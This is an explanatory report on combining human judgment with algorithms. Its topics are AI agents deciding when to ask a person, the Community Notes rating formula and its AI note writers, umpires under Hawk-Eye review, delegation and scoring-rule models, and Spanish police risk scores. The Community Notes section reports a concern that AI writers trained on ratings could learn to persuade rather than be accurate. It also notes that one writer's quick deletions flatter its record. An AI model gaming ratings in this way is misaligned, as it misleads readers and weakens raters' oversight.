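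Whether to ask a person also depends on what else that person has to do. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one busy person. Each agent can search past records for a missing fact, ask the person, or work on parts of the task that do not need the fact. If the records have a 60% chance of containing the fact, and each search finds it half the time when it is there, the first search has a 30% chance of success. That chance falls to 21% after one failure and 14% after two, so at some point the agent should stop searching and ask.

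An agent with other work to do may be better off asking early, because it can keep working while it waits. But its question may delay an answer that another agent needs more urgently. Wang and colleagues proved that no method can always find the best order by scoring each agent's question separately. Their method instead estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, it reduced a combined measure of delays, searches and interruptions by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three common rules for when to ask.

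## Community Notes: human ratings and a formula that decides

In the fact-checking experiment, one person judged each uncertain statement and had the final say on it. In Community Notes, a system on the social network X (formerly Twitter), many people judge the same case, and none of them has the final say. Volunteers write short notes that correct misleading posts or add context, and other volunteers rate each note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. A published formula then determines from the ratings which notes everyone can see under the post.

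Twitter started the system in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch, and it has grown a great deal since. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, an analysis of X's public data by the think tank R Street Institute, counted about 424,000 proposed notes in the seven months to March 2026.

### What raters know

Suppose a post says that a city has cancelled its election, and someone adds a note with a link to the city's website. A rater can open the link, check whether it supports the note, and notice whether the note sounds sarcastic. The main formula uses only the ratings, so the note's accuracy and tone can affect the decision only through the people who rate it.

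A rating can also reflect things that should not count. For example, someone may rate a note helpful because it embarrasses a politician they dislike. Collecting more ratings does not solve this if most raters dislike the same politician, just as asking more surgeons did not remove the error in a record they had all read. The pilot's first rule had this weakness because it recommended any note with at least 84% helpful ratings.

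*Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) describes the formula that replaced the earlier method. The formula selects notes liked by people who usually disagree with each other, an approach known as *bridging*. Raters give only their own reaction and do not have to predict whether a note will persuade the other side, because the formula compares reactions across viewpoints.

### From ratings to a decision

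The formula counts a helpful rating as 1, a somewhat helpful one as 0.5 and an unhelpful one as 0. It then tries to predict every rating as

μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ.

- μ is a baseline that applies to all ratings.
- iᵤ is the rater's leniency. It is high for someone who calls most notes helpful.
- iₙ is the note term, which measures how helpful people find the note after allowing for everything else.
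- fᵤ and fₙ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is positive if the two are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides.

The method is called *matrix factorisation*. The ratings form a huge table (a matrix) with a row for each rater and a column for each note, and most of its cells are empty. The formula summarises this table with two numbers for each row and two for each column. A computer adjusts all these numbers repeatedly to make the following total as small as possible, with each part summed over the ratings:

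(actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15(iᵤ² + iₙ² + μ²) + 0.03(fᵤ² + fₙ²).

The first part is the prediction error, and the other two are penalties for large values. The formula uses no information about anyone's politics, but people who consistently rate the same notes the same way get similar viewpoint values. On X, these values closely match political left (negative) and right (positive).

An example with invented numbers shows how a popular note can fail to qualify for display. Suppose the baseline is 0.2, all raters are equally lenient (iᵤ = 0), and each rater's viewpoint is either −1 (left) or +1 (right). Three notes have 20 ratings each. Wojcik and colleagues set the threshold for showing a note at a note term of 0.40.

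| | Helpful ratings from the left | Helpful ratings from the right | Share helpful | Note term | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 16 of 16 | 0 of 4 | 80% | 0.30 | No |
| Note B | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 70% | 0.50 | Yes |
| Note C | 20 of 20 | no ratings | 100% | 0.13 | No |

For note A, a note term of 0.3 and a viewpoint of −0.5 predict every rating correctly. The prediction is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 for raters on the left and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0 for those on the right. Note B is less popular, but its viewpoint is zero because both sides like it equally. Its note term is therefore its average rating minus the baseline, or 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5.

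Note C shows the effect of the penalties. Its raters are all on the left, so their ratings cannot show whether people on the right would like it too. The ratings are 0.8 above the baseline, and the note term, the viewpoint or both could account for that. Because the penalty on the note term is five times as large, the fit with the smallest total penalty assigns only a sixth of the 0.8 to the note term and the rest to the viewpoint. In effect, the formula treats a note as partisan until people on the other side also rate it well. The old 84% rule would have chosen note C and rejected the other two.

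### Extra rules

The formula runs twice. After the first run, it checks how often each person's ratings matched the notes' provisional results, and leaves out of the second run anyone who matched less than 66% of the time. It counts only ratings made before a note had a result, so people cannot pass the check by copying. In the 2022 version, this check and a similar one on note writers removed about half of all raters. According to X's *Contributor scores*, giving more weight to people with a good record also makes manipulation harder. But someone who is often right when most others are wrong will lose influence, and people who want to keep theirs may start rating notes as they expect others to.

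X (2025) describes several later additions. Raters can attach a tag saying that a note is incorrect. If this tag is more common than expected among raters who are normally unlikely to use it on such a note, the note needs a higher score, and a strong enough signal blocks it. Another rule rejects notes that both sides dislike. X also runs separate versions of the formula for different regions and topics.

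Every qualifying note must wait at least 30 minutes while more ratings come in. If a second model predicts that the note will soon lose its helpful status, X can extend the wait to as much as three hours. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) describes how notes can still disappear and return as ratings accumulate.

Raters therefore have more authority collectively than individually. No single rater can get a note shown, but a note needs support from raters on both sides to be shown. X writes the formula and can change the thresholds, but it does not choose which individual notes to show.

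### Effects on readers

Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, tested the matrix factorisation formula by showing Twitter users a misleading post either alone or with a note. In a survey of 7,387 people, notes chosen by the formula made readers 41% less likely to agree with the post's claim, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the 84% rule. In a later survey of 15,935 people, the reduction for the formula's notes was 26%. Republicans found the formula's choices more helpful than those of the simpler rules by about 10 percentage points, and Democrats by 3 points.

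Twitter also ran an experiment on the live site, randomly choosing which users could see the notes. Those who saw them were 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost the posts. Later studies without random assignment found larger effects. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites two of them. Slaughter and others found that reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. Chuai and others found that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average and roughly doubled the odds that the author would delete the post.

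Allen and others checked notes about COVID-19 vaccines and found that 97% were entirely accurate. That subject has plenty of authoritative sources, though, so notes about a breaking news story may be less reliable.

Most notes never appear. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) found that raters judged about 10% of notes helpful, a share that was falling, and that turnover among note writers was high. Some of the rest are bad or unnecessary, but many do not get enough ratings. A note now needs about 10 ratings to appear, and Miller and colleagues found that 54% of notes without a result had fewer than that.

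### AI writers

Li, De and colleagues (2025), several of whom work on Community Notes at X, proposed letting language models write notes while only people rate them in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*. They argued that people trust the notes because of who evaluates them, so who writes them matters less.

Li and colleagues also proposed using the ratings to train the AI writers, which they call *reinforcement learning from community feedback*. One model would predict how people with different viewpoints would rate a draft. The system would calculate the note term from these predictions and reward the writer when the term is high. They warned that a writer trained this way might learn to be persuasive instead of accurate, or to write bland notes that offend nobody.

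X admitted the first AI writer in September 2025. Anyone can now build one, but it must pass automatic checks on its 50 most recent notes before people see its work. For example, at least 95% of its notes must have working links. After that, its daily limit on notes depends on its hit rate, which is based on people's ratings. The hit rate is the number of helpful notes minus the number of unhelpful ones, divided by the number of its notes that have either a result or at least 10 ratings. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500.

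The largest of these writers is X's own Community Writer, which Miller and colleagues built. It uses ratings at several stages:

1. A model trained on past results picks posts that are likely to get a helpful note.
2. Two versions of X's language model Grok research the post and draft notes. One has had extra training on what people found helpful before.
3. Other models reject weak drafts. One of them compares each draft with 100 recent successes and 100 recent failures.
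4. Once a note has three ratings, another model checks every minute whether it still has a chance, and deletes it if not.

In June 2026, the Community Writer wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X showed. The number of notes shown per day rose by 86% in the year after AI writers arrived. People still covered posts that AI did not, as 30% of posts with a helpful note had no AI-written proposal, while 42% had no human-written one.

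### AI notes against human notes

Whether AI notes do better than human ones depends on how researchers compare them.

| Comparison | AI notes shown | Human notes shown |
|---|---|---|
| All notes, September 2025 to March 2026 (R Street Institute) | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| One AI writer and people on the same posts (Li and Bakker) | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| The same, using only ratings from people who rated every note on a post (Li and Bakker) | 2.4% | 1.9% |

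The first comparison probably favours AI. X gives AI writers a list of posts that users have already flagged, while people can write about any post. In addition, about 18% of human notes say that a post is not misleading, and AI writers cannot write notes of that kind.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, avoided some of these differences by running their own AI writer for three months and comparing its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. This time the AI was at a disadvantage because it had to wait until enough users had flagged a post. As a result, 66% of the human notes came first on posts that had both kinds. Human notes also had a median of 51 ratings, compared with 22 for AI notes, and the formula tends to give lower scores to notes with few ratings.

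The last comparison is fairer because the same people rated both kinds of note. The AI notes had a slightly higher average note term (0.21 against 0.18), a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The difference in the share of notes shown could be due to chance, and both shares are low because so few ratings remain. Across all the ratings, people in the political centre rated AI notes about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale, and the advantage was smaller among people on the right. The AI writer had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content.

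Since February 2026, raters have also been able to tell an AI writer what it missed. In *collaborative notes*, Grok writes a draft, people rate it and suggest changes, and Grok revises it. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analyses 19,146 versions of these notes. Grok was most likely to use suggestions that corrected a fact or added context, and the notes generally improved. They improved most when someone challenged the draft's main claim. But X showed these notes less often than other human or AI notes, largely because too few people rated them.

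### Delay

A note cannot affect people who saw the post before the note appeared. Suppose a post would get 1,000 reposts without a note, and a note cuts all later reposts by 46%. The note prevents 368 reposts if it appears after the first 200, but only 92 if it appears after 800. This may explain why Chuai, Tian and colleagues, who studied the system's introduction, concluded that notes might come too late for the early stage when posts spread fastest, even though other studies found large effects once a note was attached.

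AI writers can shorten the wait for a first draft. When the Community Writer and someone else both wrote about a post in June 2026, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time. But drafts still have to wait for ratings. In the R Street Institute's data, notes that got a result took a median of 6.0 hours if AI wrote them and 6.3 hours if people did.

In November 2025, after criticism of the delays, X also announced a pilot of a new way to combine ratings, according to *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025). Mehrotra (2026), in *X could soon alert you when a post you liked or reposted*, reports that X is working on alerts for people who liked, replied to or reposted a post that later gets a note. The alerts would reach some people who missed the note, but would not undo the reposts.

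### Organised rating

Groups can try to influence the formula by rating together. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes, Tow Center speaks to contributors* describes a note that corrected a false claim by the account Shadow of Ezra. The note gained "helpful" status after about three hours. The account then asked its Telegram channel, which had more than 160,000 subscribers, to rate the note unhelpful, and the note lost that status about a day later. The journalists found at least 20 more such appeals by that channel and another.

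Hiding a note is easier than promoting one because a note needs support from both sides, which gives each side something close to a veto. In the earlier example, if 100 more people on the left called note A helpful, its note term would stay at 0.30, because the formula already predicts that the left will like it. But if just five more people on the right called note B unhelpful, its note term would fall from 0.50 to 0.38 and X would hide it.

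The check on raters' records removes some of these attackers, and X's model for spotting unstable notes checks for sudden bursts of ratings. Neither stops people who behave normally until they want to hide a particular note. In simulations, *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that the formula suppressed a substantial fraction of genuinely helpful notes. Real raters are also unrepresentative. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) found that a small minority supplies a disproportionate share of ratings and is more politically polarised than other contributors.

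### Agreement and truth

The formula measures agreement between people who usually disagree, not accuracy. It can pass a false note that both sides find plausible, or fail to pass a true one that one side refuses to accept. The rule about the "incorrect" tag partly addresses the problem of false notes. The finding that 97% of vaccine notes were accurate suggests that agreement is a good guide to accuracy on that subject.

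The second problem is harder to measure, because studies of the notes that X shows do not include the good ones it holds back. It is probably worst in politics, where the R Street Institute found that X showed only 5.7% of human notes, compared with 15.8% of AI notes. A note can have dozens of mostly positive ratings and still not appear if those ratings come from one side. Lowering the threshold would show more of these notes, but also more partisan ones.

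Training AI writers on ratings could make the first problem worse. If raters tend to miss a certain kind of error, such as a source that does not quite support the claim, training will not teach the writer to avoid it. The Community Writer partly guards against this with a model that compares screenshots of a note's sources with the post. Li and colleagues suggested having two AI systems argue for and against a note, so that raters would see its weaknesses before rating it.

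### Too many notes for the raters

Li and colleagues also worried that AI writers would produce more notes than people could rate. So far, AI notes have used raters' time more efficiently than human notes. The R Street Institute found that X collected 304 ratings for each AI note it showed and 908 for each human one. In June 2026, the Community Writer's notes received 22% of all ratings, partly because it deletes unpromising notes quickly. Those deletions also make its record look better, since many of the deleted notes would otherwise have been rated unhelpful.

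AI writers could still discourage the people who write notes, although the number of human notes stayed fairly stable up to March 2026. Another concern is that the six dominant AI writers belong to X itself, as DiResta (2026) points out in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*. According to Miller and colleagues, the Community Writer follows the same rules as any other AI writer, its code is public, and people's ratings still determine which notes appear. But X now drafts many of the notes and also writes the formula that scores them, so raters increasingly choose among corrections proposed by the company's own AI.

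### Other platforms

Meta, YouTube and TikTok have introduced similar systems. Meta ended its professional fact-checking programme in the United States and now has notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta's *Community Notes* says that the community, not the company, decides what gets written and rated.

The 2026 midterms were the first nationwide US vote since that change. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, found that the notes did correct politicians, but that the volunteers behaved differently from professional fact-checkers and some notes did not check a fact. Volunteers may also depend on the professionals they are replacing. Zhao and Naaman, cited by Miller and colleagues, found that community fact-checks on common topics of misinformation tend to build on professional ones. On X, AI writers often cite Reuters,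 Snopes and other news and fact-checking organisations, so they too would have less to cite if those organisations did less checking.

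## Tennis umpires: effort and honesty when a machine can overrule

Community Notes raters may change how they rate to keep their influence. People might likewise change how they judge, or how hard they try, when a machine can overrule them. Professional tennis is a good place to look for such changes, because cameras recorded where balls landed before and after umpires' calls became subject to review.

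Usually, nine line umpires called balls in or out, and a chair umpire could overrule them. In March 2006, top tournaments began letting players challenge these calls using Hawk-Eye, a system that reconstructs the ball's path from six to ten cameras with an average error of 3.6 mm. If Hawk-Eye's result differed from the umpires' call, it replaced the call. Players had two or three challenges per set and lost one only if it failed.

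The machine could overrule an umpire only when a player challenged the call. Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *Human Responses to AI Oversight*, found that review corrected 34% of the close balls that umpires had wrongly called in and 22% of those they had wrongly called out.

Unlike the surgeons and nurses, line umpires have no clear source of information that the machine lacks. Their case is therefore useful for studying how people respond to the threat of correction, but not what a system loses by ignoring what people know.

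### Before and after review

Almog and colleagues studied 698 men's singles matches from 2005 to 2008. In 109 of them, Hawk-Eye only served broadcasters and recorded data. In the other 589, players could use it to challenge calls. The pool of umpires, their training and their positions on court stayed the same.

The data gave the position of each bounce but not the umpires' calls, so the researchers worked out the calls from what happened next. For example, if a player hit a ball out but won the point, the umpires must have called it in. Lists of challenges showed which calls Hawk-Eye had reversed. The researchers checked their method against video of 43 matches.

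Before review, umpires were wrong about 0.6% of all bounces, but they were wrong about 14% of those within 100 mm of the line and 33% of those within 20 mm. The table shows the results from the paper's November 2026 version for every 100 balls within 100 mm of the line.

| Mistake | Without review | With review, umpires' first calls | With review, after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out ball called in | 5.6 | 6.2 | 4.1 |
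| In ball called out | 8.3 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Total | 13.9 | 12.5 | 9.0 |

The umpires' first calls seem to have improved by 1.4 percentage points. After the researchers allowed for differences in distance, speed and type of match, the improvement was 1.1 points and could be due to chance.

There is better evidence that umpires started making different mistakes once their calls could be reviewed. They called "in" on 49% of balls that landed within 20 mm of the line, up from 43%. The mistake rate rose by 8.6 percentage points for balls that landed up to 20 mm out and fell by 7.7 points for balls that landed 20 to 40 mm in. Almog and colleagues compared the change just outside the line with the average change in the first 40 mm inside it and found a difference of 14.5 points (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 25.9). When they used only events held both with and without review, the difference was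 10.2 points and could be due to chance.

The rules gave umpires a reason to favour "in". If they call an out ball in, a challenge ends the point with the right winner. If they call an in ball out, play has already stopped, and the chair umpire must decide whether to replay the point or award it, which often angers one of the players. An earlier version of the paper estimated that review made umpires care 37% more about avoiding wrong "out" calls. Within a match, after Hawk-Eye reversed an "out" call, umpires shifted towards calling close balls in by 11.5 percentage points more than after a challenge that upheld such a call.

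Umpires showed little sign of relaxing when they knew that Hawk-Eye might catch their mistakes. They told in balls from out balls about as well as before, and mainly changed how they called the doubtful ones. Their mistake rate fell by 2.3 percentage points on balls within 100 mm of the line during rallies, but rose by 7.3 percentage points on serves within 20 mm. Embarrassment may have kept umpires alert, because a large screen showed the result of each challenge to the whole stadium. People might respond differently to a system that corrected them in private.

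An organisation can misjudge the value of a review system if it ignores how people change their decisions in response. If umpires had kept making their old mistakes and review had corrected the same share of each kind, 10.2 mistakes per 100 close balls would have remained instead of 9.0. This calculation therefore understates the value of review if the two kinds of mistake are about equally bad, but overstates it if calling an out ball in is more than about four times as bad as calling an in ball out.

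### The same response in baseball

Major League Baseball introduced a similar system in 2026. The umpire calls each pitch a ball or a strike, and the batter, pitcher or catcher can ask an automated system to check the call. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.1 million calls since 2015 and 8,447 challenges from 2026. Of those challenges, 53.6% succeeded.

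Baseball umpires called a smaller strike zone in 2026 than the earlier trend predicted. Among fastballs close to the edge, they called strikes on 25% of those outside the zone, compared with an average of 42% from 2015 to 2025. In both periods, they wrongly called balls on about 15% of those inside the zone. The boundary between their strikes and balls was as sharp as the earlier trend predicted. As in tennis, umpires seem to have changed which way they called doubtful cases more than how well they could judge them.

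After a successful challenge, umpires tended to move the disputed edge of the strike zone in the right direction for the rest of the game, but Lee and colleagues could not detect the change at the start of the next game. The league also changed its definition of the strike zone in 2026, so review may not be the only reason the zone is smaller.

### Tournaments without line judges

Many tennis tournaments have since stopped using line judges. Wimbledon switched to automated calls in 2025. It kept 80 former line judges as assistants on court, but they had no say over calls, according to *You still cannot be serious!* (City St George's). The 2026 US Open had no line judges either (SUPER.TENNIS, *Nobody Shouts OUT Anymore*). In its two main stadiums, red lights on the net posts now signal faults and out balls, according to *US Open's new red-light system enhances service fault and out calls*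 (Dickson, 2026).

Full automation makes sense when people know nothing that the machine does not, but it can leave nobody to take over when the machine fails. Front Office Sports' *Wimbledon's Rollout of Automated Line Judges Has Been Rocky* reports that Wimbledon's system missed several points of one match because of a human error. When a shot by Sonay Kartal landed long and the system did not register it, the chair umpire had the point replayed instead of calling the ball out, and Kartal won it.

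### Less reason to gather information

Umpires have to watch the ball, but other people may choose whether to look for information. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, study a firm that can give the final decision to an employee or an AI system. The employee has less reason to investigate if the AI will usually decide anyway. The firm may therefore leave the decision to the employee, or even prefer a less reliable AI.

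In one of their examples, a lorry driver might choose a route through a friend's town. Suppose the firm's best route saves it £100 and the driver's favourite saves it £90. The driver gets a benefit of 1 from the favourite and 0.5 from the firm's best route. The AI finds the firm's best route with probability E. The driver finds out about the routes with probability e, and the effort reduces the driver's benefit by e²/2. Whichever of the two lacks the final say reports its findings to the other. If neither finds anything, the lorry takes its usual route, which saves nothing.

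If the AI has the final say, the driver's search matters only when the AI finds nothing. The driver therefore gains (1 − E)e − e²/2 from searching, which is highest at e = 1 − E. If the driver has the final say, finding the favourite brings 1 instead of the 0.5E expected from relying on the AI, so the best effort is e = 1 − 0.5E. The firm's average saving in pounds is

- 100E + 90(1 − E)e if the AI decides
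- 90e + 100E(1 − e) if the driver decides.

| AI's chance of finding the best route | Driver's chance if the AI decides | Firm saves | Driver's chance if the driver decides | Firm saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | not applicable | not applicable | 100% | £90.00 |
| 20% | 80% | £77.60 | 90% | £83.00 |
| 50% | 50% | £72.50 | 75% | £80.00 |
| 80% | 20% | £83.60 | 60% | £86.00 |
| 95% | 5% | £95.20 | 52.5% | £92.40 |

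With the 50% AI, the firm does better if the driver decides, even though the driver sometimes picks a route that is wrong for the firm. The firm would do better still with the 20% AI, because the driver would search harder, and best of all with no AI. Giving the AI the final say becomes worthwhile only when it is about 89% reliable. Athey and colleagues add that a firm might choose a biased AI whose suggestions the employee dislikes, so that the employee works harder to avoid them.

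These numbers depend on how strongly people respond to incentives. Fact-checkers spent less time on a statement when the AI was more certain, but their own information became only slightly worse. The model also leaves out any shame umpires feel at being overruled, which may have helped keep them attentive.

In the model, an AI with the final say uses the driver's discovery only when it has found nothing itself. A system that always uses human input gives people more reason to look. In the surgery example, when the surgeon finds scar tissue, her finding changes the booking even though the forecasting model has already made a forecast. She would have less reason to look if the hospital gave her adjustments less weight.

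### When to let an informed person decide

People may also have different goals from the organisation. *Persuasion Meets Delegation* (2019) describes the general trade-off in which giving a biased person more discretion makes better use of what they know but reduces the organisation's control over the decision.

*Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) studies an organisation that sees an algorithm's prediction and can either act on it or pass the decision to someone with private information. Xu proves that delegating is strictly better only if that information could lead the person to either of two decisions, and the organisation would agree with either one if it had the same information.

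Xu's main example is child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where the system automatically accepts reports with a high enough risk score and a social worker decides the rest. Suppose an agency considers a missed case of maltreatment four times as bad as an unnecessary investigation, so it should investigate when the risk is above 20%. But suppose the social worker finds investigations burdensome and investigates only when the risk is above 40%. They then disagree about any case between 20% and 40%.

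The next table covers 100 reports that the algorithm rates at 50% risk. In each row, the worker's information raises the risk for half the reports and lowers it for the other half. The error score adds 1 for each unnecessary investigation and 4 for each missed case.

| Risk after the worker's information | What the worker does | Cost if the worker decides | Cost if the system investigates all |
|---|---|---|---|
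| 45% or 55% | Investigates all | 50 | 50 |
| 30% or 70% | Drops the 30% cases | 75 | 50 |
| 10% or 90% | Drops the 10% cases | 25 | 50 |

The worker in the second row knows more than the one in the first but makes worse decisions for the agency. The information is just strong enough to give the worker a reason to drop cases that the agency would investigate. In the third row, the worker drops only cases that the agency would drop too.

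Always keeping a person in charge can therefore do harm. Xu proves that for some predictions, delegating is worse than letting the system decide, unless the organisation and the person want exactly the same thing or the person's information can settle a case for certain. The result assumes that the organisation knows how biased and how well informed the person is, which is hard to measure in practice.

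Sometimes the agency would benefit from the worker's information but not from the worker's decision. Suppose the algorithm gives 100 reports a risk of 30%, and the worker can tell that 20 have a risk of 10% and the other 80 have a risk of 35%. Investigating all 100 would cost 70. The worker would drop them all, at a cost of 120. If the agency learned which 20 were safer and dropped only those, the cost would be 60. But a worker who wants fewer investigations has a reason to describe all 100 as safe.

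### Exaggerating to get the same result

Giving people's reports less weight may not protect a system from such bias, because people who know the weight can exaggerate to offset it. Suppose a hospital's algorithm moves its forecast by half of any adjustment a surgeon reports. A surgeon who wants 30 more minutes can report 60. With any fixed weight w that she knows, she can get a change of d minutes by reporting d/w. If the hospital does not limit her reports, she in effect makes the decision.

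Learning the weight from past cases does not necessarily help. Suppose the surgeon always wants a fifth more extra time than she expects to need. For an operation that needs 25 extra minutes, she wants 30, so she reports 60 because the algorithm gives her report a weight of 0.5. The algorithm learns that her reports are too high and lowers the weight to 0.42, so next time she reports 72. The weight then falls to 0.35 and she reports 86. Her reports keep growing, but the algorithm always adds 30 minutes to the booking.

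### What people can credibly say when their aims differ

The hospital could drop the formula, read the surgeon's report and book whatever time it considers best. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed this situation in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), a study of *cheap talk*, meaning messages that the sender loses nothing by sending and the receiver cannot check. They showed that when the two sides' aims differ, the sender can credibly give only a range, not an exact number. The ranges become fewer and wider as the aims move further apart.

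Suppose an operation needs between 0 and 60 extra minutes, with every value equally likely, and only the surgeon knows the number. The hospital wants to book exactly that, but she wants 4 minutes more. If the hospital believed exact numbers, she would always add 4. The most informative arrangement that can last has three messages:

| Message | Extra minutes the operation needs | Extra minutes the hospital books |
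|---|---|---|
| "A little" | 0 to 4 | 2 |
| "Some" | 4 to 24 | 14 |
| "A lot" | 24 to 60 | 42 |

A surgeon whose patient needs 24 extra minutes would like 28. That is equally far from the 14 minutes she gets for saying "some" and the 42 she gets for saying "a lot", so she does not mind which she says. She prefers "some" if the patient needs less than 24 and "a lot" if the patient needs more. She therefore has no reason to lie, but the hospital learns only whether the patient needs more or less than 24 extra minutes.

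The next table gives the average squared error of the booking when the hospital relies on these messages and when it lets the surgeon set the booking herself. Without any information from her, the error would be 300.

| Minutes she wants beyond the need | Number of credible messages | Error with messages | Error if she sets the booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 20 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 76 | 16 |
| 10 | 2 | 175 | 100 |
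| 15 | 1 (no information) | 300 | 225 |

In this example, the hospital always does better by letting the surgeon decide than by relying on what she says. Letting her choose freely up to a ceiling would do slightly better still. If she wants 4 minutes too many, the best ceiling is 56 extra minutes, which lowers the error from 16 to about 14.6. The example favours the surgeon's own choice because she knows exactly how long the operation will take. Real surgeons also make random errors, which can make a free override worse than the model alone.

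### Paying for improvement on the model

The hospital can keep the decision and still learn exact numbers if it gives the surgeon a reason to be honest. One way is to pay her in proportion to

(y − a)² − (y − r)²,

where a is the model's forecast, r is her reported forecast and y is the actual length of the operation. She earns money if her forecast was closer than the model's, loses money if it was further away, and gets nothing if she repeats the model's number. If the hospital asks for an adjustment instead, r is the model's forecast plus her adjustment.

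To see why honesty pays, let μ be the length she expects after considering everything she knows, and s² the variance that remains. The expected value of (y − a)² is s² + (μ − a)², and that of (y − r)² is s² + (μ − r)². Her expected payment is therefore proportional to

(μ − a)² − (μ − r)².

Her report does not affect the first part. The second part is a penalty that is zero only when r = μ, so if she is risk-neutral, meaning she cares only about the average payment, she does best by reporting exactly what she expects.

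Suppose the model forecasts 120 minutes, the surgeon expects 145, and the hospital pays 1p per squared minute.

| Her report | Expected payment |
|---|---|
| 120 | £0.00 |
| 130 | £4.00 |
| 145 | £6.25 |
| 160 | £4.00 |
| 170 | £0.00 |
| 180 | −£6.00 |

If the hospital uses her report as its forecast, its squared error falls from (y − a)² to (y − r)². The payment is always proportional to that improvement, so her expected payment is the expected improvement times the rate. In the earlier surgery example, the surgeon's knowledge cut the mean squared error from 400 to 80, so at 1p per squared minute she would earn an average of £3.20 per operation.

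The rule also rewards effort. If the rate equals what each squared minute is worth to the hospital, the surgeon receives the full value of any improvement, so she will look for more information whenever it is worth more than the effort of finding it. The hospital then keeps none of the benefit unless it lowers her fixed pay. At a lower rate, she would still report honestly but have less reason to look for information.

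The rule would pay umpires nothing for line calls, because tournaments treat Hawk-Eye's reading as the truth, which means nobody can improve on it. This fits the decision to replace line judges.

*Market scoring rules*, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in the early 2000s, extend the idea to many forecasters. Each person can replace the current forecast, and their payment depends on how much they improve it. The model's forecast can come first. Suppose the model forecasts 120 minutes, one surgeon changes this to 145, a second changes it to 150, and the operation takes 150. At 1p per squared minute, the first surgeon earns £8.75 and the second 25p. The £9 total depends only on the first and last forecasts, so asking more people does not by itself increase it. But someone who can report more than once may at first hide information or mislead the others, and collect the payment later.

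### Risk, missing outcomes and other interests

The surgeon's payment depends partly on luck. If she reports 145 minutes and the operation takes 165, she earns £16.25, but if it takes 125, she loses £3.75. The payment varies in proportion to how far her report is from the model's forecast. If the typical error in her own forecast is 20 minutes, her payment typically varies by £10 around its average of £6.25. By reporting 140 instead, she gives up only 25p on average and reduces the variation to £8. A surgeon who dislikes risk will therefore report a number too close to the model's forecast.

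If surgeons hold back by a consistent proportion, the algorithm can learn to scale their reports up. The hospital could also pay in chances to win a fixed prize, much as the fact-checkers' accuracy raised their chance of winning $20. In theory, people's attitude to risk would then not affect their reports, because everyone prefers a higher chance of the prize. An employer that cannot charge people for bad forecasts can add a fixed amount to every payment. Cancelling only the losses would give people a reason to gamble on extreme reports.

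The rule also needs an outcome to compare with the forecast. If checking outcomes is expensive, the organisation can check a random tenth of cases and pay ten times as much for those. This leaves average pay unchanged but makes each person's pay less predictable. Random checks do not solve the selective labels problem. A loan officer could avoid being scored by giving bad reports on doubtful applicants, because the bank would refuse them and never learn whether they would have repaid. People may also influence the outcome. A surgeon who has forecast that an operation will take 160 minutes could work more slowly to make the forecast come true.

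Payment may not outweigh other interests either. Suppose the surgeon gains 20 pence for every minute that her report shortens the booking, because she can fit more patients into the day. If the hospital pays p pence per squared minute, she does best by reporting 10/p minutes too few. That is 10 minutes if p is 1, and 5 if p is 2. As with her adjustments, the algorithm can correct for this only if the gap is consistent. An organisation that cannot afford to pay enough can limit the size or direction of the corrections it accepts, as the Spanish police do with their risk scores.

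## Spanish police risk scores: corrections allowed in one direction

When a woman in Spain reports violence by a partner or ex-partner, the police use a system called VioGén to rate the risk that he will attack her again. The rating determines how much police protection she gets. Officers can raise it if they think she is in more danger than the system calculated, but they cannot lower it.

The interior ministry introduced VioGén in July 2007. By January 2025, officers had used it for more than 7.1 million assessments in the cases of over 831,500 women, according to the ministry's protocol for the current version (Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad, 2025). Catalonia and the Basque Country have their own tools.

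### From a questionnaire to protection

An officer first listens to the woman's account without reading out survey-style questions, then fills in a form about the violence, the man's behaviour, the woman's situation, any children and any aggravating circumstances. *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (Martínez Garay, 2025), an outside assessment by academics in Valencia, describes the 2019 version of the form, which had 35 risk indicators. The officer marks each indicator "yes", "no" or "not known", and a formula turns the answers into a rating. The ministry keeps the formula's weights secret.

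The table shows the current ratings and the share of active cases at each level in 2021. The figure for "low" includes a lower level that no longer exists.

| Rating | Main police measures | Next routine assessment | Active cases in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Emergency numbers, safety advice, contact by phone or in person | Within 60 days, or 90 if no court measures are in force | 87% |
| Medium | Interview in person, occasional patrols at her home and work | Within 30 days | 12% |
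| High | Frequent random checks on the man's movements, request for a tracking device | Within 7 days | 0.8% |
| Extreme | Permanent protection in person, intensive surveillance of the man | Within 72 hours | 11 cases |

Each level adds to the measures below it. These measures are compulsory, although officers can add others.

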